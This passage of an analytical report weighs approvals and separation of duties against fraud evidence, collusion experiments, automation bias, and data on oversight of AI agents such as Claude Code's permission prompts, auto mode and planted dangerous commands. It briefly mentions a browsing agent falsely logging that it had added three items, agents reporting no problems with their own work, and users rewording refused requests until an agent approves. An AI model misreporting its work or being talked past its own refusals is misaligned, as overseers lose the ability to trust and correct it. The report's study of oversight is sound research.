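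A firm could try to compensate for losing most of its witnesses by training the remaining employees to recognize fraud, but the evidence that this would work is much weaker than ACFE's report suggests. ACFE reports that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. Since 67% of the organizations in the study trained their employees, most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. After adjusting for that, trained employees were about 1.2 times as likely to submit such a tip.

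The remaining employees also need someone to report suspected fraud to. Many whistleblowers go to a person they know instead of a formal hotline, and 32% of those in the study first told their direct supervisor. A firm that replaces both clerks and supervisors with agents would lose some of the people who receive tips as well as some who give them.

### Larger losses when people collude

Separating duties forces a thief to find a partner, yet the frauds with partners in the ACFE study were much more expensive.

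| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Nearly half of the frauds involved collusion, and those frauds cost the most. This doesn't show that separation of duties fails, because separation works mainly by preventing people from stealing alone, and the data don't include the frauds it prevented.

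Suppose 100 employees at firms that don't separate duties each steal $55,000, for a total of $5.5 million. The firms then separate duties. Ninety of the employees give up because they can't find a partner or are afraid to ask. The other ten each find a partner, and each pair steals $125,000. Total losses fall 77% to $1.25 million, but every remaining case involves collusion and the median loss has more than doubled. An examiner who saw only the remaining cases could think that the firms were worse off.

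People who collude also have to share the money. Two people who split a $125,000 fraud evenly get $62,500 each, not much more than the typical lone thief takes. Someone who has to recruit a partner may therefore attempt only larger thefts.

Some frauds, such as bribery, require a partner whatever the firm does, and 62% of corruption cases involved more than one person. The partners were often outsiders. Losses were higher when the fraudster worked with a supplier ($240,000) or a customer ($372,000) than with other employees ($200,000). Dividing work among employees offers limited protection against a buyer who takes money from a supplier, because the price can be too high even if every internal document is genuine.

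The comparison does show that fraud can happen even when duties are separated. Experiments can measure more directly how readily people collude. The comparison also gives a reason to be careful with agents that hold several roles. Many of the lone thieves in the study could probably reach only part of a process, so their $55,000 median is a poor guide to what one person could take by misusing such an agent.

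ACFE includes separation of duties in its fraud prevention checklist, but not among the 18 controls for which the study compares losses. Readers therefore can't tell from the study how much less organizations lose when they separate duties.

### Weaknesses that public companies disclosed

Company disclosures under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act explicitly mention separation of duties. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) covers 261 companies that disclosed a material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004. Under the auditing standard of the time, a material weakness was a control problem that left more than a remote chance of a material misstatement getting into the accounts undetected. The companies described 493 problems in total.

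| Type of problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Specific accounts, such as inventory or income tax | 119 |
| Training, including too few qualified staff | 82 |
| End-of-period reporting and accounting policies | 68 |
| Deciding when to record revenue | 55 |
| Separation of duties | 45 |
| Account reconciliation | 45 |
| Subsidiaries | 35 |
| Senior management, including override | 23 |
| Technology, including access to accounting systems | 14 |
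| No details given | 7 |

About 17% of the companies therefore reported inadequate separation of duties. The PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* gives the example of someone who earns a commission on a sale, approves the loan agreement for it and reconciles the bank account.

Ge and McVay divided the companies into five groups by market value and found separation problems spread almost evenly, with 18% to 20.5% of these problems in each group. Insufficient staff was only sometimes the reason. So hiring more people does not automatically separate duties, and a large company that replaces staff with agents can't assume its size will protect it. Banks accounted for 14% of the separation problems and 8% of all problems, though the 14% is only six cases.

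Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, examined 779 companies that disclosed weaknesses and found that they tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker, more complex, faster growing or more likely to be restructuring than other companies. Many of these conditions could cause trouble on their own. If a struggling young company has weak controls and later reports false profits, the weak controls may have made the fraud possible, or financial pressure may have caused both the weak controls and the fraud.

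The finding about restructuring matters for firms that reorganize around AI. Ge and McVay suggest that downsizing can leave gaps in controls that used to work. A company could replace its payables staff with a perfectly accurate agent and discover a year later that one of those employees had been the only person comparing two accounts.

These disclosures include only the weaknesses that managers or auditors found and reported. Ge and McVay found that, among otherwise similar companies, those audited by large firms were more likely to disclose a weakness, perhaps because large auditors look harder. The disclosures also concern the accuracy of financial statements, so they miss most ordinary theft. For example, a $90,000 billing scheme would rarely be material to a company with $1 billion in revenue.

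### Weak controls, fraud and the cost of capital

Companies with weak controls produce less reliable accounts. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (Ashbaugh Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2006) found lower-quality accruals at companies that reported control problems. Accruals are amounts a company records before cash changes hands, such as unpaid bills, and they involve a lot of estimation. The link seems to come mainly from honest mistakes rather than manipulation, which fits the idea that checkpoints detect errors but offers little evidence on whether they deter fraud.

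Accountants have long disagreed about whether controls prevent fraud by top managers, who can override them. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested this using auditors' opinions on controls from 2004 to 2007 and frauds revealed between 2005 and 2010. They included only frauds revealed after the auditor had reported on controls, since auditors often discover a weakness because a fraud has just exposed it.

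When Donelson and colleagues matched companies that had material weaknesses in their controls with similar companies that didn't, fraud later came to light at 2.49% of the former and 0.92% of the latter. Companies with weaknesses were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to have fraud revealed, although more than 97% of them had none revealed. Disclosing a weakness could attract investigators, who then find more fraud. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the result held when the researchers excluded cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness.

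Only weaknesses in entity-level controls predicted fraud, not weaknesses in particular processes. Entity-level controls affect the company as a whole, such as a strong internal audit department or deep accounting expertise. Only five cases involved a fraud in the same area as a weakness in a specific account or process.

This is the best evidence here against valuing each checkpoint separately. An executive who wants to falsify profits can choose among many accounts, so one more approval in accounts payable will hardly hinder them. Such approvals may still be useful, because they exist to stop clerks, buyers and suppliers from stealing, whereas Donelson and colleagues studied top managers who falsified accounts.

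If a firm keeps a strong internal audit department, it may be able to automate individual steps safely as far as fraud by executives is concerned. Keeping that department strong would be harder if automation also reduced the number of people in the firm who understood the accounts. Expertise is itself one of the entity-level controls, and training and staffing were already the second most common problem in Ge and McVay's data.

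Weak controls may also raise a company's cost of equity, the return that shareholders require for holding its stock. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009) found in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk* that companies with control deficiencies had a higher cost of equity after allowing for other risks. When auditors confirmed that a company's controls had changed, its cost of equity changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. For a company with $200 million of equity, one percentage point is $2 million a year, enough to pay for about 167,000 approvals at $12 each.

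Beneish, Billings and Hodder (2008), in *Internal control weaknesses and information uncertainty*, similarly found that unaudited disclosures of weaknesses were associated with a 1.8% fall in share prices, after allowing for normal market movements, and a 0.68 percentage point rise in the cost of equity. But Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007), in *Internal control weakness and cost of equity*, studied companies filing their first reports under Section 404, the part of the Act that requires an assessment of controls. Companies with weaknesses had a higher cost of equity, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for basic company characteristics and for bias in analysts' forecasts.

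Evidence from companies whose controls changed is more persuasive than comparisons between companies, because a company's industry and age change little from one year to the next. Still, a company that repairs its controls may also have new managers or better finances. Investors probably care about serious weaknesses, but the size of the penalty is uncertain, and none of these estimates applies to a single missing approval.

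### What exempting small companies saved and cost

One change in the law comes closer to showing the effect of removing a check. Section 404(b) of the Act requires an outside audit of controls. According to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), Congress in 2010 exempted companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Their managers still had to assess the controls, but no outside auditor had to confirm the assessment.

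Small companies had reason to complain about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because some audit costs don't shrink with the company. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) finds that compliance costs larger companies more but is a heavier burden for smaller ones.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what exempt companies gained and lost between 2007 and 2014. They estimated the saving by comparing the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018).

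| Effect of having no outside audit of controls | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Lower audit fees | $388 million saved |
| Lower operating performance, because companies did not fix weaknesses | $719 million lost |
| Fall in market value that came late, because companies did not disclose weaknesses | $935 million delayed |

Most of the $935 million is a transfer between investors and not a loss to the economy, so the last two amounts should not be added to give a total cost of $1.65 billion for the exemption. If a company hides a weakness, its share price stays too high for a while. People who buy during that time overpay, and the sellers gain the same amount. The delay is still unfair to the buyers and may send money to the wrong companies.

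Even excluding it, the exemption cost $331 million more than it saved. That difference is uncertain, partly because the saving includes only audit fees, and companies may also have saved their own employees' time. The $719 million also depends on an estimate of how well companies would have performed if they had found and fixed their weaknesses. The saving may have changed since 2014, too. Supporters of the requirement expected compliance to get cheaper as companies and auditors gained experience, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

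The $331 million can't be applied to a purchasing department, because the exemption removed a check on controls, while a firm that uses agents may remove the controls themselves. Fraud was only part of the problem with the exemption. Without an outside check, managers reported that weak controls were working and didn't fix them, and their companies performed worse. The same could happen if an agent assesses its own work and reports no problems. The firm would see the saving on its next invoice, but the cost would be spread over several years of slightly poorer results.

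## Experiments on second approvers and human reviewers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single check, which is hard to do with audit and fraud data because organizations differ in many ways besides their controls. Researchers can have some people decide alone and others in pairs, or plant an error and see whether a reviewer finds it. But the participants are often students playing for a few euros, so the results are a better guide to why checks fail than to how often they fail in real firms.

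### What a second approver should add

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining the judgments of people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, it goes ahead if at least one reviewer approves it. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) sets out the algebra. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy of two approves it with probability p², and a polyarchy of two with probability p(2 − p). A hierarchy therefore lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

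Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good orders and 10% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good orders approved | Bad orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 1% |
| Either may approve | 99% | 19% |

If 20 of the factory's next 1,000 orders are bad, one approver stops 18 of them. A second approver stops another 1.8 on average and wrongly rejects about 88 more good orders. At $5,000 per bad order, the second approval saves $9,000. But reviewing 884 orders at $12 each costs over $10,600, before counting delays to the good ones. So a first approval can be well worth its cost when a second is not. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes this trade-off between the benefits and cost of more evaluation.

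A firm can also create a polyarchy by accident if it lets employees reword refused requests and submit them to an AI agent again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting a bad order approved, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. A manager would probably remember the earlier refusals, so repeated attempts would be less likely to work.

All these figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If each misses a share m of bad orders, and r is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

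m² + r × m(1 − m)

We can think of r as the share of cases in which the second reviewer copies the first. When m is 10%, two independent reviewers miss 1% of bad orders. If r is 0.5, the two reviewers miss 5.5%, so the second approval in the example above is worth $4,500 instead of $9,000. The values of r in this table are illustrative.

| Reviewers, each missing 10% | r | Bad orders that both miss |
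|---|---|---|
| Two people who judge separately | 0 | 1.0% |
| Two people who read the same summary | 0.2 | 2.8% |
| A person who copies an AI's advice half the time | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Two copies of one model with the same documents | 0.9 | 9.1% |

A person and an AI model usually have different miss rates. Suppose an AI screen misses 5% of bad orders and a person working alone would miss 20%. If they judged independently, together they would miss 1%. If the person copies the AI half the time, together they miss 5% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 3%. The person then catches only 40% of the bad orders the AI missed, compared with 80% when judging independently.

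Using a different model for the second review, instead of another copy of the first, may not make their errors independent. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used a model from one family to check the work of models from another, and cautioned that models from different families could still make similar errors.

An AI reviewer can catch many more errors if it checks a draft against the original records. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, reviewed AI drafts containing planted errors and could look up lines of the company's financial statement one at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and a planted error may be easier for a model to recognize than one it would make itself. Still, the reviewer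 missed errors here because it had not looked at the relevant line, which a firm can fix by giving it more access and time.

### When two people decide about a bribe

Many organizations require two people to agree on sensitive decisions, a rule called the four-eyes principle. Experiments on this rule mostly adapt a game by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999). In the game, one player can send money to another, the "official", who can do the sender a favor in return that harms other people.

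Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants play a version of this game for ten rounds with the same partners. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, each worth 5 euro cents, and the experimenter tripled the amount. If the briber sends 5 units and the official accepts and returns the favor, both end the round with 23 units and the public loses 24. If the official instead keeps the money without returning the favor, the official ends with 27 units, the briber with 7, and the public loses 4.

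In some groups, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the deal failed, so either official could veto it.

With one official, corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time. With two, the rate rose to 47% when each received as much as a lone official would have, and to 42% when they had to share the bribe. Officials who objected often gave way, and 73% of disagreements with full bribes and 53% with shared bribes ended in a corrupt deal. If all the officials had held to their first choice, the rates would have been about 24% and 22%, close to the rate for a lone official. In their chats, 56% of statements argued for a strategy for making money from the briber over several rounds, while only 12% mentioned the harm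 to others.

However, officials in pairs were not significantly more likely than lone officials to accept the money. They were more likely to deliver the favor afterwards, because they worked out that this would bring larger bribes in later rounds. A deal could fail because a lone official kept the bribe without delivering the favor. The experiment therefore shows that pairs are better at keeping a corrupt bargain, not necessarily that they are less honest.

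*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, among both bribers and officials and in both China and Germany. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. The experiment's public data file, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), lists 504 students from the universities of Kassel and Nankai.

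In an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018), the second person was on the briber's side, so two people had to agree before they could pay a bribe. This rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game lasted several rounds. Horten (2018) notes in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that these two bribers could not talk to each other, whereas the groups in the experiments that found more corruption could.

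To test whether this mattered, Horten had 177 people play five rounds in groups of three, with one player as a firm and two as officials. The firm started each round with €6 and each official with €2. If the firm offered a bribe and both officials accepted, the firm ended with €12 and each official with €4. Some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

| | Each official accepts | Both accept | Implied r |
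|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Chat | 52% | 41% | 0.56 |

The last column applies the formula above to the chance that an official accepts a bribe. Without chat, the second official gave exactly the protection expected if the two officials decided independently. Talking made the officials' choices much more alike without making either noticeably more corrupt. This was a student's seminar paper, and the participants received snacks instead of the money, so the exact value of r means little. The experiment still offers a plausible explanation for the conflicting results. As a simple precaution, two approvers could record their decisions before discussing them.

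### Shared gains and shared blame

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) describes a game in which two players could lie about their die rolls. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw the report, rolled in private and reported another number. In the main version, if the reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. They played 20 rounds. The researchers paired 280 people across seven versions of the game, and another 36 people played both roles themselves.

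| Version | What the second player earned | Matching reports |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | The number reported, if both matched | 81.5% |
| High fixed reward | €6 for any match | 76.5% |
| Low fixed reward | €1 for any match | 61% |
| Fixed pay | €1 whatever the reports | 41.5% |
| One person in both roles | The number reported, if both matched | 55% |
| Expected if everyone is honest | – | 16.7% |

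Paying the second player a fixed amount halved the number of matches, though some people still lied for their partner's benefit. The first player's behavior mattered too. In the main version, all five second players whose partners reported a six every time reported a match every time, compared with five of the other 15. An approver whose bonus depends on the same sale as the salesperson's is in a similar position to the second player in the main version, so firms have good reason not to tie approvers' pay to what they approve.

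Later research supports the basic finding but suggests that this experiment may overstate the effect. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that a replication by Wouda and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people, found more joint dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. It also found more when financial incentives were high and when the dishonesty harmed nobody else. Margarita Leib, who studies ethical decision-making, says that joint dishonesty is contagious and suggests that managers act on early signs of it.

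Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* gives several reasons why a second signature can increase corruption. Colleagues who sign together develop sympathy for each other, and one may overlook the other's offense out of solidarity. Each can also treat the other's silence as an excuse. Controls may also signal distrust, which weakens the motivation of people who would have been honest anyway. Lambsdorff concludes that the four-eyes principle does not help against corruption, though it helps prevent costly individual errors, for example by requiring a second signature on large bank transfers.

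The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. In Schikora's and Horten's games, the bribe reached both officials automatically, so nobody had to approach a colleague, reveal a crime and risk being reported to the boss. A dishonest buyer at the factory would have to take that risk to recruit the department manager. The experiments are closer to a supplier bribing a whole purchasing committee.

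### People checking a machine's answers

Researchers studied how people review automated advice long before AI agents existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied aviation, medicine and the military and attributed overreliance on automation to how people divide their attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk pays a forged invoice because an agent recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag.

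Automation bias seems weaker among people who know the work and have a reason to do it well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it used online workers with no stake in tasks such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend. An employee who approves hundreds of payments outside their own specialty may resemble those online workers more than the experts.

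But AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. That percentage is not a good measure of how well they resisted bad advice, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. For example, if the AI had wrongly contradicted a correct estimate 100 times, the experts would have given in 38% of the time.

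A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 370 results mostly from before generative AI, found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Their 2026 update covers generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The gain over people alone was 0.53 and the shortfall against the better performer was 0.35, though only 171 results allow the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples.

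Adding a reviewer costs money and can make a good system less accurate. Suppose an AI model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer fixes 30% of its errors but also overturns 5% of its correct answers. The fixes add 3 percentage points and the overturned answers subtract 4.5, so accuracy falls to 88.5%.

This counts against a human checkpoint whose only purpose is accuracy, particularly where AI is clearly better than the reviewer. It counts less against approvals in general, because results vary widely between experiments and many of the tasks involved producing something with AI, not approving finished work. An average of task scores also doesn't measure whether a person would have refused to pay a fraudulent supplier. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they could not establish that the division of labor was the cause.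 A manager who knows the plant and an agent that compares every line of an invoice divide the work this way.

### Reviewing what an agent did

Checking an agent is harder than checking a single answer because the reviewer may have to follow dozens of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. In one study, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and look through a record of its actions.

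| Task | Attempts that still ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These figures combine the agent's errors with the person's failure to fix them, so they are not miss rates. They do show that having a person in charge was far from a guarantee of success. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart contained only two.

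The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work to 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This is a problem for any approver who reads an agent's account of how it chose a supplier, because a reasonable process can still end with the wrong bank account.

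For a final study, again with 12 people, the researchers built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface were. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants. A firm that measured only review time would have considered the new design a success.

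### Time, volume and accountability

The rate at which the pathology experts changed correct answers to wrong ones stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. The sample was too small for a formal test, so this is only a hint that hurrying reviewers may affect the size of their errors more than the number.

*Counting the Bandages* helps show what happens when the workload grows but review time does not. The experiment counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If a reviewer has two hours for 40 drafts, four of which are wrong, one lookup per draft would catch about 1.3 errors on average. Checking four drafts completely and skipping the rest would catch only 0.4.

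Spreading attention thinly therefore makes sense if the aim is to catch as many errors as possible. But all 40 drafts would then carry a reviewer's approval while still containing more than two-thirds of the errors. These catch rates come from an AI reviewer, and people may not do as well with a single lookup. A person might also be less attentive on their fortieth draft than on their first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down or adding reviewers when the queue exceeds it.

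Reviewers also respond to the personal consequences of checking or not checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and interface. But colleagues may reward a reviewer for not checking. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chance to overstate their performance for money and assigned each a leader who could check the report. Participants considered leaders who checked less often more moral, trustworthy and competent, and entrusted them with more money in a later game. Leaders gained this benefit when the cheating helped both sides, but not when it came at the leader's expense. A manager who approves everything may therefore be popular for it, and an employer that wants careful reviews has to offset that reward.

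### If the approval is only a rubber stamp

One could object that a firm loses little by dropping the signature of a manager who approves forty requisitions in ten minutes, because the manager catches almost nothing and delays every order. The approval could even let more bad orders through if it makes employees less careful. Suppose 0.5% of orders are bad when employees know that nobody else will check. If the share rises to 0.7% when a manager also signs, and the manager catches 20% of the bad orders, 0.56% still get through, which is more than with no approval.

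The objection is right about some approvals, and the experiments on reviewing agents suggest it will apply to more of them as people supervise longer tasks. But an approval with a low catch rate may still deter misconduct.

*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when the game included a monitor who could detect, report and punish it, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. In the earlier decision rule, the manager's approval caught 20% of bad orders and discouraged another 40%. If the manager stops reading the orders but employees don't know it, the approval is still worth $10 per order, about the same as the cost of the delay.

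That protection lasts only as long as employees believe someone reads their requests. An employee who gets an absurd order approved learns that nobody does, and may tell colleagues. The monitor in the experiment could also punish people, a power that a manager with forty requests waiting may never use. Deterrence is therefore a reason to keep a real chance of detection, but not necessarily to require a signature on every order.

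That chance can be small if the penalty is large. In one version of the game by Abbink and colleagues, each corrupt pair risked losing all their earnings and leaving the experiment. This risk significantly reduced corruption, even though participants typically underestimated it. Horten gives the risk as 0.3% per corrupt deal. At that rate, an employee who submitted 100 dishonest orders would have about a 26% chance of getting caught. A firm could create a larger risk by thoroughly investigating one order in fifty, without delaying the other 49.

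Responsibility is a separate reason to keep a person involved. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites earlier research in which delegating an action to a machine could make people feel less responsible and behave more dishonestly. An employee who would never forge a receiving report might still tell an agent to get a payment through by Friday. Requiring that employee to sign for the agent's payments may restore some of their sense of responsibility. Adding more signatures could weaken it, since Lambsdorff argues that each signer can hide behind the others. For this purpose, making one person answerable for a payment is probably better than having three people approve it.

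A firm can also improve a weak approval instead of removing it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for reviewing debt cases that courts decide without hearing from the person sued. Reviewers must check whether the creditor's documents meet a list of requirements, and the tool points them to the evidence for each. Across 204 paired comparisons, people using the tool made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the legal time limit. They also worked 24% to 34% faster. Their confidence rose modestly, roughly in line with their accuracy.

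This result is better than the one from the interface for supervising agents. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because a reviewer can compare an address with a document in seconds, whereas checking "all the tuna appetizers" requires searching for what the agent left out. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer is much easier than working it out. A redesigned approval at the factory might therefore show the manager the supplier's bank details next to the ones on file, and omit the agent's reasons for choosing the supplier.

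Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same paper. This lowers r in the formula. It takes more time because the reviewer has to do some of the work from scratch, so it makes most sense for large or unusual payments.

Reviewers also need to look at some cases that the AI does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance program. When people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI found. When people also did ordinary reviews, 25 to 27 jurisdictions reached it, because those reviews could find kinds of errors that the AI could not detect.

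*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing reviewers by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many they catch. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. With planted errors, a firm could measure, rather than guess, whether a manager is rubber-stamping. If the factory planted 50 bad requisitions over a year and the manager stopped 30, the catch rate would be about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. If the manager stopped only two, the firm would know it had to redesign the approval or find another control. The test would not measure deterrence, though.

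## How approvals are changing where AI agents are in use

Software development is the best place to see how people handle approvals once they have agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public interface for developers, while no other field exceeded a few percent. The study also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

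### From approving each action to watching

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.

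Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting Claude partly support this. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

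Something other than experience may explain the change in people's behavior. The figures cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have wanted auto-approval from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and that the default setting pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

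Approvals let users prevent mistakes, whereas users who watch an agent often interrupt it only after it has done something wrong, so watching works best when they can undo the damage. Only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. This figure follows one company over time, while the rise in interruptions comes from comparing new users with experienced ones, so the two findings are compatible. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so people may have intervened less because they had less to correct, though Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

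Most turns are short enough to supervise easily, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand lasted at least 25 minutes or so in the autumn of 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but they leave the agent to choose when a person checks its work. Because Claude asks about decisions it is unsure of, the user may never see a mistake it makes confidently.

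### Permission prompts that people almost always accept

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users accepted 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

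A 97% acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, though some of those rejections were probably requests for changes rather than refusals. People still seem more willing to push back on one decision about the direction of the work than on the fiftieth request to run a command.

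Anthropic also tested how well people read the prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers added very little to the automated check, stopping six of the 116 commands it missed. Using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the automated check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. However, the testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that constant confirmations do not make people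 safe, but points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the commands.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Many people stopped approving individual actions because Anthropic changed the default, and their employers may never have weighed the advantages and disadvantages. Large organizations had more say because the new mode was optional at first on the enterprise plan, to give administrators time to review it.

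### The person who asks and the person who checks

A permission prompt goes to the person who gave the agent the task. If that person stops answering prompts, they give up a chance to catch the agent's mistakes, but this doesn't remove a second person's approval, because the prompts never required one. In the factory, a purchasing agent might stop confirming each email that an AI agent sends to a supplier, but the department manager would still have to approve the order.

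In software, the second person usually reviews a pull request, a proposed set of changes, before it is merged into the main code. Anthropic reports that teams at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run Claude Code with the automated check, and that their engineers then receive finished pull requests to review. This is an AI chain of the kind that Demirer and colleagues modeled. A firm can drop hundreds of prompts this way and still keep its separation of duties, but it can lose that separation even with every prompt in place if the person who runs the agent is allowed to merge the result alone.

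Public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, provide data on this second kind of approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source projects at 224 organizations that work on AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 2,860 repositories that had both human-written and agent-written pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) provides an earlier snapshot.

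| Study | Pull requests counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
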